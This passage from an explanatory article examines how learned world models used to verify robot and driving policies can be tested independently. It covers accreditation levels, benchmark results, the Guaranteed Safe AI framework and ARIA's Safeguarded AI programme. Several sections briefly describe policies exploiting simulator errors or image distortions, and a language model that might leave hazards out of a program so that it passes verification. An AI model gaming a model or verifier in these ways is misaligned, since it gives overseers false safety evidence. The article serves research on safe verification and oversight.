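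The cap also requires exchangeability again, because the developers choose it from recorded calibration runs. When the filter intervenes, the robot backs away or retracts its arm, and the calibration runs may contain no such movements. The model may then predict them badly, and the cap may be too small while the robot is trying to recover. Calibrating with the filter on would include these movements, but the new cap would change when the filter intervenes, and so change the runs again.

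## How can a world model be tested independently of the policy?

Recalibrating after each update measures a world model's errors only on runs of the latest policy. An independent test also measures them on other behaviour, before developers rely on the model's predictions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue that a world model's results should not count as safety evidence without such a test.

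In conventional simulation, engineers build the simulator from physics, check it against measurements, and then use it to test a policy they don't yet trust. A learned world model is itself an untested component. It generates futures that nobody has recorded, so there is often nothing to compare them with. In safety-critical engineering, *accrediting* a simulator means establishing that it is accurate enough for one declared use, and Oefinger and colleagues want developers to accredit world models too.

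### Five levels of evidence

They propose five levels, each of which requires all the levels below it.

| Level | What developers have to show | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The generated video is coherent and stable | Nothing about the policy |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different runs | The model responds to the policy |
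| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality under stated conditions and for a stated length of run, and the system refuses other inputs | Results are valid within those limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | A method separates the model's failures from the policy's | Failures outside the limits are visible, but results there still don't count |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Results in the model correlate with real results | Results within the limits count as safety evidence |

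At L0, developers compare the statistics of generated and real videos. At L1, they command a manoeuvre and check whether the video shows it. L2 also requires a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Oefinger and colleagues suggest conformal prediction or ensemble disagreement for this, although ensemble disagreement can miss a change as simple as a slippery floor. L3 requires records of real failures.

The correlation at L4 is too weak a criterion for safety. If a model computes one tenth of every policy's real failure rate, as in the earlier example, its failure rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, yet it still passes unsafe policies. Accreditation for safety therefore also needs a limit on the difference between computed and real failure rates. The ladder is an initial proposal that leaves open whether its levels are sufficient and in the right order.

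### Better images, worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips of real drives, each paired with a commanded manoeuvre such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then inferred from each generated video which manoeuvre and path the car had followed.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
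| Distance from real video statistics (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with features more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Runs that show the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Runs that end within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of at most half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

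Vista generated better images, but Epona followed commands better. Two models are too few to show how often image quality and command-following diverge, and the network that inferred the paths has an average error of 0.77 metres even on real video. Epona's advantage is much larger than that error, but even Epona showed the wrong manoeuvre in 46% of runs. A policy that steers correctly could therefore crash in the model, or a dangerous one could avoid crashing. The test compared the generated motion with the command, not with a real car's motion, so neither model has reached L2.

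Larger studies of robot models also found that good images are not enough for evaluating a policy. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 324,000 generated segments and found that following actions faithfully over long runs matters more for policy evaluation than short-term visual realism. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations and found that larger models did not consistently follow actions more faithfully.

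### Holding out policies and actions

Developers usually test a model on held-out recordings. If the same policy produced both the training and test recordings, a wrong model can pass, as the cart model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 would. The benchmark that Ma and colleagues built has this limitation. It keeps test episodes out of training, but a test episode can come from a policy whose other episodes trained the model.

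Developers should therefore keep every run of some policies out of the model's training data and use those runs for testing. For the cart, one step of the stronger policy, u = −2.2x, would be enough to show that the model is wrong.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared results in a video model with results in a conventional simulator. The video model underestimated success for actions like those of the policy that had supplied training data, and overestimated it for unfamiliar actions. It still ranked the policies correctly, but developers who checked it only on the familiar policy would have concluded that its estimates were conservative.

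A test also needs actions that the policy would not choose in a given state. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero error on an expert's runs by learning what usually follows each state, without learning what the action does. It proposes combining familiar states with familiar actions that the expert did not choose there. For example, the cart's original policy pushes with −0.5 at one metre and −0.25 at half a metre. If the developers apply the −0.25 push at one metre, the real cart moves to 0.75 metres, but the wrong model predicts 0.55. This exposes the error without an unusually strong push.

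Yang and colleagues go further and test actions that should fail. They alter a successful sequence of actions, for instance by weakening the grip, releasing an object early or tilting the wrist, and measure how often the model still shows success. They call this error *optimism bias* and found it across the systems they tested. They think it comes from training data that consist mostly of successes. A test on recorded successes would not reveal it, because a model that always predicts success would always be right. Their test doesn't require recorded failures, because basic physics determines what the altered actions should lead to.

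Tests on several held-out policies can support a statistical claim about a new one. Suppose the developers measure the gap between computed and real failure rates for 19 policies. By the argument behind conformal prediction, a 20th policy's gap has a 95% chance of being no larger than the largest of these, provided that all 20 policies come from the same process. If the 20th was chosen by a search inside the world model, the other 19 must have been chosen by similar searches, because such a search favours policies whose failure rates the model underestimates.

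### Video models compared with real robots

Google DeepMind carried out one of the largest comparisons of a world model with real robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Its researchers retrained the video model Veo 2 to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements, then ran eight versions of one policy family on five table-top tasks, both in the model and on a two-armed robot. The project included more than 1,600 real trials. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

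The model ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The researchers also edited the starting images to add a new background, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to handle, and rebuilt these scenes in the laboratory. For the policy that did best under ordinary conditions, predicted and real success across the types of change correlated at 0.86.

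The *mean maximum rank violation* was 0.06, or six percentage points. For each condition, this metric takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across conditions. The tests used unfamiliar scenes, but all eight policies were related in that they had learned from human demonstrations, so the tests don't show what happens after a policy is optimised inside Veo.

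Other comparisons report higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989 for eight policies, measured against a public leaderboard of real-robot results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each, but its model received the actions recorded in the real runs. The policy never reacted to a generated image, so the study didn't test whether the model's errors would mislead the policy.

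*PlayWorld* (2026) comes closer to a held-out-policy test. Its model learned from a robot playing with objects on its own, and the researchers used it to evaluate other policies that differed in architecture, training data and task. The correlation with real success was 0.88. A correlation over only a few policies is a rough guide at best, and *Beckmann World Models* (2026) calls its own correlation, over seven versions of a policy, merely descriptive.

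Absolute errors matter more for safety. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in an ordinary video model and an improved one with those in a conventional simulator, across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points in the ordinary model and 7.1 in the improved one. The ordinary model tended to show failed grasps as successes, especially when success was rare. The improved model's average bias was only 0.4 points, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out.

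The direction of the bias also differs between systems. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two video models made real-robot tasks look easier than they were, while Veo made them look harder. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another worse.

An average error of seven points is too large to show whether a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs. The real trials are also imprecise. *PlayWorld* used 20 per policy, and a policy that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. After 90 successes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Checking a claimed rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real runs without a failure, and developers who have done those runs don't need a model to establish the bound. The published comparisons support using video models to choose which policies to try on a real robot, but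 not to replace the real trials.

### Where and when policies fail

A world model can predict a success rate correctly and still be wrong about the failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks. It also repeated the simulator's runs to see how much results vary by chance.

For success rates, the best model had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator, while the repeated runs reached 0.94. The 0.60 is much lower than the figures above, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task instead of averaging over tasks. For the stage at which policies failed, the same model's correlation was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for the repeated runs. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs. In one video model's runs, the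 figure was 6% and most of the failures happened later, when the robot put a block down, so developers who trusted that model would have tried to fix the wrong skill.

Zhang and colleagues also tested changes to the scene. They found 60 pairs of similar conditions where a policy's success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points, and ran the same pairs in each video model. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the model understated the difference. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

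A safety specification usually covers a range of conditions. If the world model smooths over the point at which a policy starts to fail, a safety proof can cover conditions in which the policy nearly always fails.

### Simulators learned from driving logs

Driving companies have many recordings, but most show normal driving. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how comma.ai trained a simulator on up to 400,000 one-minute segments, or about 6,700 hours. The company then trained a policy inside the simulator and deployed that policy in a driver-assistance system.

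In a test of unusual steering, the simulated car was commanded to drift half a metre to one side over 25 frames. Across 1,500 runs, it drifted in the right direction but not far enough. A simulator with this error could make a steering mistake look less serious than it is.

The simulator also receives a few frames from later in the original recording, so each run tends to end where the human driver ended up. This helps in training because it shows the policy how to recover from a mistake, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety test, which has to measure how often the car fails to recover. In the ledge example, it would be like giving the model frames of the robot already on the far side.

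Goff and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. Other drivers in this simulator cannot react if the car swerves towards them. The images contain distortions that grow as the car leaves its recorded path, and the policy learned to use them as a clue to the correct action. This is another case of model exploitation, and the policy would lose that clue on a real road.

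More human driving data would not fill every gap. Lou Tiancheng, the founder of the self-driving company Pony.ai, argues in KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate* that a model trained only on human driving learns how people respond to other people. They may respond differently to an AI driver, even one that drives better, so developers have to observe those reactions. The obvious source is a company's own fleet, but its logs depend on how its policy drives, so using them brings back the dependence between model and policy that independent tests are meant to remove.

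### Failures that are too dangerous to record

Developers often can't safely collect the runs that would be most informative about a danger. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that a world model must handle many poor actions, which are rare in robot data and sometimes unsafe to try. They also point out that methods for predicting a model's errors work worst in unexplored situations, where developers most need them.

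It takes about 96 visits to the ledge to estimate the probability of a fall to within ten percentage points. In normal operation, the robot would make that many visits in about 96,000 crossings, which would take more than two and a half years at 100 crossings a day. Sending the robot there deliberately would take much less time but cause about 48 falls.

The developers could stage the failure safely by hanging the robot from a slack safety line, placing it on the ledge 96 times and counting how often the line has to catch it. They would then learn, without any damage, that the shortcut policy falls on roughly half its crossings. This works only if the line does not steady the robot, the robot arrives on the ledge much as it would in a real crossing and, most importantly, the developers already know that the ledge is dangerous.

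Google DeepMind's researchers looked for unknown dangers by using Veo to generate scenes with hazards and watching what the policy did in them. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. The experiments confirm that the dangers found with Veo were real, but they don't show how many Veo missed. To estimate that, the researchers would also have to stage a random sample of scenes in which Veo predicted safe behaviour.

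Data from other fleets or human operators can help if they act differently from the policy. Data from the cart's original policy determine only that a − 0.5b = 0.5. If a second fleet uses u = −0.8x and its carts move to 0.2 times their previous distance, then a − 0.8b = 0.2, and the two equations give the correct values a = 1 and b = 1. This requires the carts to be alike. If the second fleet's motors were 20% stronger, the same calculation would give b ≈ 1.53, an error of more than 50%. If every fleet avoids a dangerous action, their combined logs contain no data on its effects.

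Internet video shows far more accidents than any one fleet has, but usually without a record of the actions that led to them. Liu and colleagues learn from such video which next states are plausible, and use a separate model to infer what action would lead to each. They then try the action for which the world model's prediction differs most from the plausible state. Across nine simulated tasks, this roughly halved the data needed to train the world model. On a real robot, trying that action could cause the failure the developers want to avoid.

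Physics simulators can produce any number of falls without harm. Wang and colleagues note that their assumptions can be made explicit, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer may choose the wrong friction value, but not because of a gap in the policy's data. Agreement between a physics simulator and a learned model is therefore better evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same runs. Much of this advantage disappears if the engineer tunes the simulator until it reproduces the policy's runs, as developers often do. Hand-written models also have other problems, which matter for proposals to base safety guarantees on them.

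### What current guidance requires

According to Oefinger and colleagues, the latest treatment by a standards body is a 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE, which lists world models as an emerging simulation technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results. Existing standards for road vehicles require developers to state the conditions under which a system is safe. For a learned model, those conditions depend on its training data, so developers cannot simply specify them in advance.

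Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* is more specific, although it is a framework for design, procurement and audits, not a law. It makes the deployer responsible for showing that the learned environment is valid for the intended use before anyone trusts it. A system trained in simulation also needs real-world validation before deployment. Developers should measure how well results transfer to real conditions and how the system behaves at the limits of what the model can represent, and record which simulator version they used.

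The framework includes the question of whether anyone has tested transfer independently, but it doesn't define independence or specify a number of runs or an acceptable error. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet blocking a robot's camera. If a separate safety check uses the same camera, it may repeat the robot's mistake. An outside team has much the same problem if it tests a world model only on recordings from the developer's own policy.

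## Do proposals for guaranteed safe AI escape the circularity?

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI can escape the circularity where people already know the rules of the environment, as they do for a board game or a computer program. It is much less clear whether they can for an AI system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems, because someone has to learn the world model from data, and the most relevant data may come from the system itself.

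### The 2024 framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Their definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate these effects. An overapproximating model allows everything that could really happen and possibly more, so its errors can only make a proof harder. The interval from 0 to 0.95 for a fall from the ledge is an overapproximation. A proof against the fitted ledge model would not count as a guarantee under this definition, because that model contains no falls. However, the definition includes no test for whether a model meets the requirement.

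The framework allows an imperfect model. As in the tight simulation lemma, an error of at most ε per step only weakens the guarantee, here to a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001 or less. This ε has to hold for the policy being verified, so measuring it on an older policy's runs brings the circularity back.

### Where the model would come from

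Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if successfully built. The ranking is not based on whose data each model uses, but readers can infer that from how each kind of model is built.

| Level | World model | Dependence on the verified system's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | High if those runs are the main evidence |
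| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Complete if it learned only from those runs |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against human-made ones | Partial, since scientific models give an outside check |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Limited to numbers fitted to those runs |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | None for the laws, but possible for the starting conditions |
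| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

Starting conditions matter at Level 4 because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends not only on physics but also on facts about human cells, which someone has to learn from observation. Level 5 avoids data altogether but supports few specifications, because each must hold in every possible world. It can support a limit on the robot's motor commands, which concerns only the policy's output, but not a guarantee that the robot never falls, because in some possible worlds every action causes a fall.

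Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some parts of self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They expect that models for those systems will have to be built by machine learning or some other automatic method. One option is to have language models write the world model as a readable program. Another is to infer a distribution over theories from data, which leads to the Bayesian bounds on harm discussed earlier.

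The methods that depend least on data are therefore the hardest to apply to general-purpose AI systems. Developers can mix levels by combining a rigorous model of a sensor with a looser model of the system's users, but a proof that depends on the users' behaviour is then only as reliable as the looser model.

### The chess argument

Skalse, one of the framework's two lead authors, defends learned models in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat a chess-playing AI within a certain number of moves. They could have people play against it and retrain it after every loss, but people might overlook a winning strategy. Alternatively, they could train a second network to predict the rules of chess and verify the AI against that model. The case for the second method rests on four premises:

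1. The rules of chess are easier to learn than good play, so a position can be unfamiliar to the policy without being unfamiliar to the model.
2. Developers can estimate how often the model is wrong, and use it only in situations that its training data cover.
3. They need not worry that the model will deceive them, even if they worry about the policy.
4. A verifier can consider every reply the model allows, including those that human testers would miss.

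The claim about deception is plausible for a network that only predicts the result of a move. The claim about the verifier is true of any exhaustive method, but checking every line of play quickly becomes impractical as the number of moves grows.

However, simple rules are not enough to make a model reliable. The cart's motion follows a formula with only two unknown numbers, but you could not work them out from even a million runs of its original policy. The model needs data from other behaviour, which for chess could be games of random legal moves. A situation unfamiliar to the policy *need not* be unfamiliar to the model, as Skalse writes, but it will be if both have learned from the same games.

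Measuring the world model's error rate gives only limited assurance. Suppose a chess model correctly predicts the results of a million randomly chosen moves. With 95% confidence, it is wrong on at most three moves in a million. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so the model could still be wrong in about 10³⁴ of them, and a policy optimised against the model may steer towards those positions.

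Leaving a legal reply out of the model is worse than allowing an illegal one, because an omission can make the proof false, while an extra reply only makes it harder. The rare *en passant* capture lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. A model learned from games without this capture may treat it as illegal, and the verifier could then pass a policy that loses to it.

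Skalse accepts that the AI might target the model's errors, and claims only that the guarantee would be much better than one based on human testers. That seems right for chess with varied training data. But Skalse also notes that the developers could write down the rules of chess, which would avoid the circularity because the model would not depend on anyone's games. The argument is therefore most convincing where a learned model is unnecessary.

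### When people are part of the environment

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the policy to be safe for each. This works in chess because the rules limit the opponent's moves, so a model can allow every legal move without predicting which one the opponent will choose. People in an organisation have far more options, and the AI system may change which ones they choose.

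Suppose an AI system prepares a company's payments, and an employee checks each one. One in 500 of these payments is fraudulent, and the employee has caught 95% of the fraudulent ones in the past. The specification allows one fraudulent payment in 5,000.

| Assumption about the employee | Rate of fraudulent payments | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, as in the records | 0.0001 | Yes |
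| Comes to trust the AI and catches 50% | 0.001 | No |
| May do anything, including approve everything | 0.002 | No |

If the developers fit the model to the records, the proof fails once the employee stops paying attention. A model that allows any behaviour is sound, but the policy then fails verification. To get a proof that is both valid and useful, the developers must show that the employee will always catch at least 90%. They could measure the cart's motor on a test bench, but the employee's attention may depend on how often the AI system makes mistakes.

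Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example when they criticise safety claims based on test drives. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the test results would then no longer apply. The same change would invalidate a world model fitted to those drives. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and recommend assuming that distribution shift will occur.

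Some specifications avoid the problem. To prove that the payment system never sends money without a signed approval, developers need a model of the software and the signature scheme but not of the employee's judgement. The proof would not show that the approved payments are honest.

### How much does the model have to predict?

In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter thinks it is very likely unworkable to build an understandable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. To approve an AI's code, such a model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, which probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Making the model conservative would not help, because if it could not distinguish the two, it would block all code.

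A defender of the framework replies that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. The sceptic objects that the relevant variables can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. The defender concedes that verifying some complex safety properties would need a very capable model, but expects narrower properties to be useful too. For example, a detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is harmful, even if the AI that designed it knows many things the model leaves out.

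The defender's argument is stronger when the specification is narrow, but a narrow model still needs the right data. For example, the ledge model only had to predict whether the robot would fall, and it got that wrong.

### When the world departs from the model

A proof gives no protection where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for a model that people can read, but in a black-box simulator, the assumption that steering right on the ledge is safe may be hidden among millions of parameters.

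They also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, its world must be fairly predictable, so a sufficiently accurate model of that world should be possible. But developers could still lack a way to obtain that model, or to recognise it among others that fit the same data.

Dalrymple and colleagues' practical answer is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching off a self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so the backup has to keep driving. They would give the backup a smaller set of safety requirements and a model with weaker assumptions.

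Like the filters that react to prediction errors, the backup works only if a harmless error comes before a harmful one. In the ledge example, the first observation that contradicts the model is a fall. The backup also needs its own proof. If the model behind that proof came from the same runs as the main model, both could fail in the same situations.

Developers can also limit how long a proof has to hold. The system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again by the end of a fixed period. With an error of at most ε = 0.001 per step, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ gives a guarantee of 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Shorter periods do not help if the model is wrong about a step that can be fatal on its own.

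### World models written as programs

If the circularity comes from fitting a model to runs, one way to avoid it is to write the model without using runs. A *code world model* is a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes this program from rules that a person has stated in plain language. The framework accepts the program only if it has the right format and keeps certain conditions true in test runs, such as a count never going below zero. A second language model can also review the program.

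Schwoebel and colleagues use these programs mainly to generate training data for language models, but they also tested the programs' accuracy. They wrote the true rules of three small simulated worlds by hand, one of which tracks a software team's backlog. The generated programs matched the true rules in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every run. The programs also correctly answered every question far outside the usual range, whereas a neural network trained on 10,000 recorded moves got them all wrong.

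These programs needed no recorded runs, so a policy's habits could not have biased them. But the people who state the rules can make mistakes, and the checks do not show that the rules are true. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none reproduced every rule correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues say the remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, the step that turns raw observations such as camera images into the program's variables.

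The ledge example shows both problems. If someone writes the program without knowing that the robot can fall, the program will leave out falls and still pass any check that the robot is always in exactly one place. Someone who knows about falls can write that a robot on the ledge either falls or recovers, but still needs data to estimate the probability of 0.5. Even a correct program is of little use if the camera system mistakes the ledge for the floor.

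The method also works only where people can state the rules and describe the situation with a list of variables. Schwoebel and colleagues leave domains based on raw images to learned models. The lead author works for Quome, the company behind the framework. The comparisons use worlds whose true rules are known, so they do not show how well people can specify the rules of a real one.

### Learning and verifying together

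Delgrange's research agenda keeps learned world models and has a verifier check them during training. The verifier would also track how much confidence its results warrant as the model and the policy change. If the safety margin got too small, it could reject a policy update, request more data or direct exploration to the states that matter most. In the warehouse example, it would mark the rarely used shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

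One possible basis is *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in every model compatible with the data. Delgrange notes that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Most current estimates of a latent model's error also assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds while the policy is changing.

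The proposal addresses the circularity directly by requiring the verifier to detect missing data. It doesn't yet explain how the verifier would do this reliably, and ensemble disagreement often fails at this task.

Delgrange calls the long-term goal a *foundation world model*, a lasting model that many tasks can share. Data from many tasks and policies would probably cover more situations than data from one policy's runs. In a new situation, a language model would write a program to serve as a provisional world model. A verifier would look for inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The agent would then use the revised program to act and collect new data.

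Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. This could create a new kind of model exploitation, because leaving the forklifts out of a program makes it easier to prove that a route is collision-free. The reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new observations, including those from routes the agent would not normally take.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

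The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since moved £18 million from developing specialised AI models to tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that paying a separate team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped a planned second funding round for applications that control physical systems, and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

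Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, several theory projects have closed and others continue, including one on formally certifying AI agents. In September 2026 the agency was still accepting applications to build and verify security-critical components.

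The verifier has become much less of an obstacle since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even simple software properties took extensive specialised work. AI can now find proofs of hard open problems in mathematics and write them in a form a computer can check. But a proof checker takes the world model as a premise and does not test whether it is true. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to examine them.

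Cybersecurity suits this approach because people have already defined what each instruction in a program should do, much like the rules of chess. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the model can still omit physical properties of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited such properties to compromise some formally verified systems.
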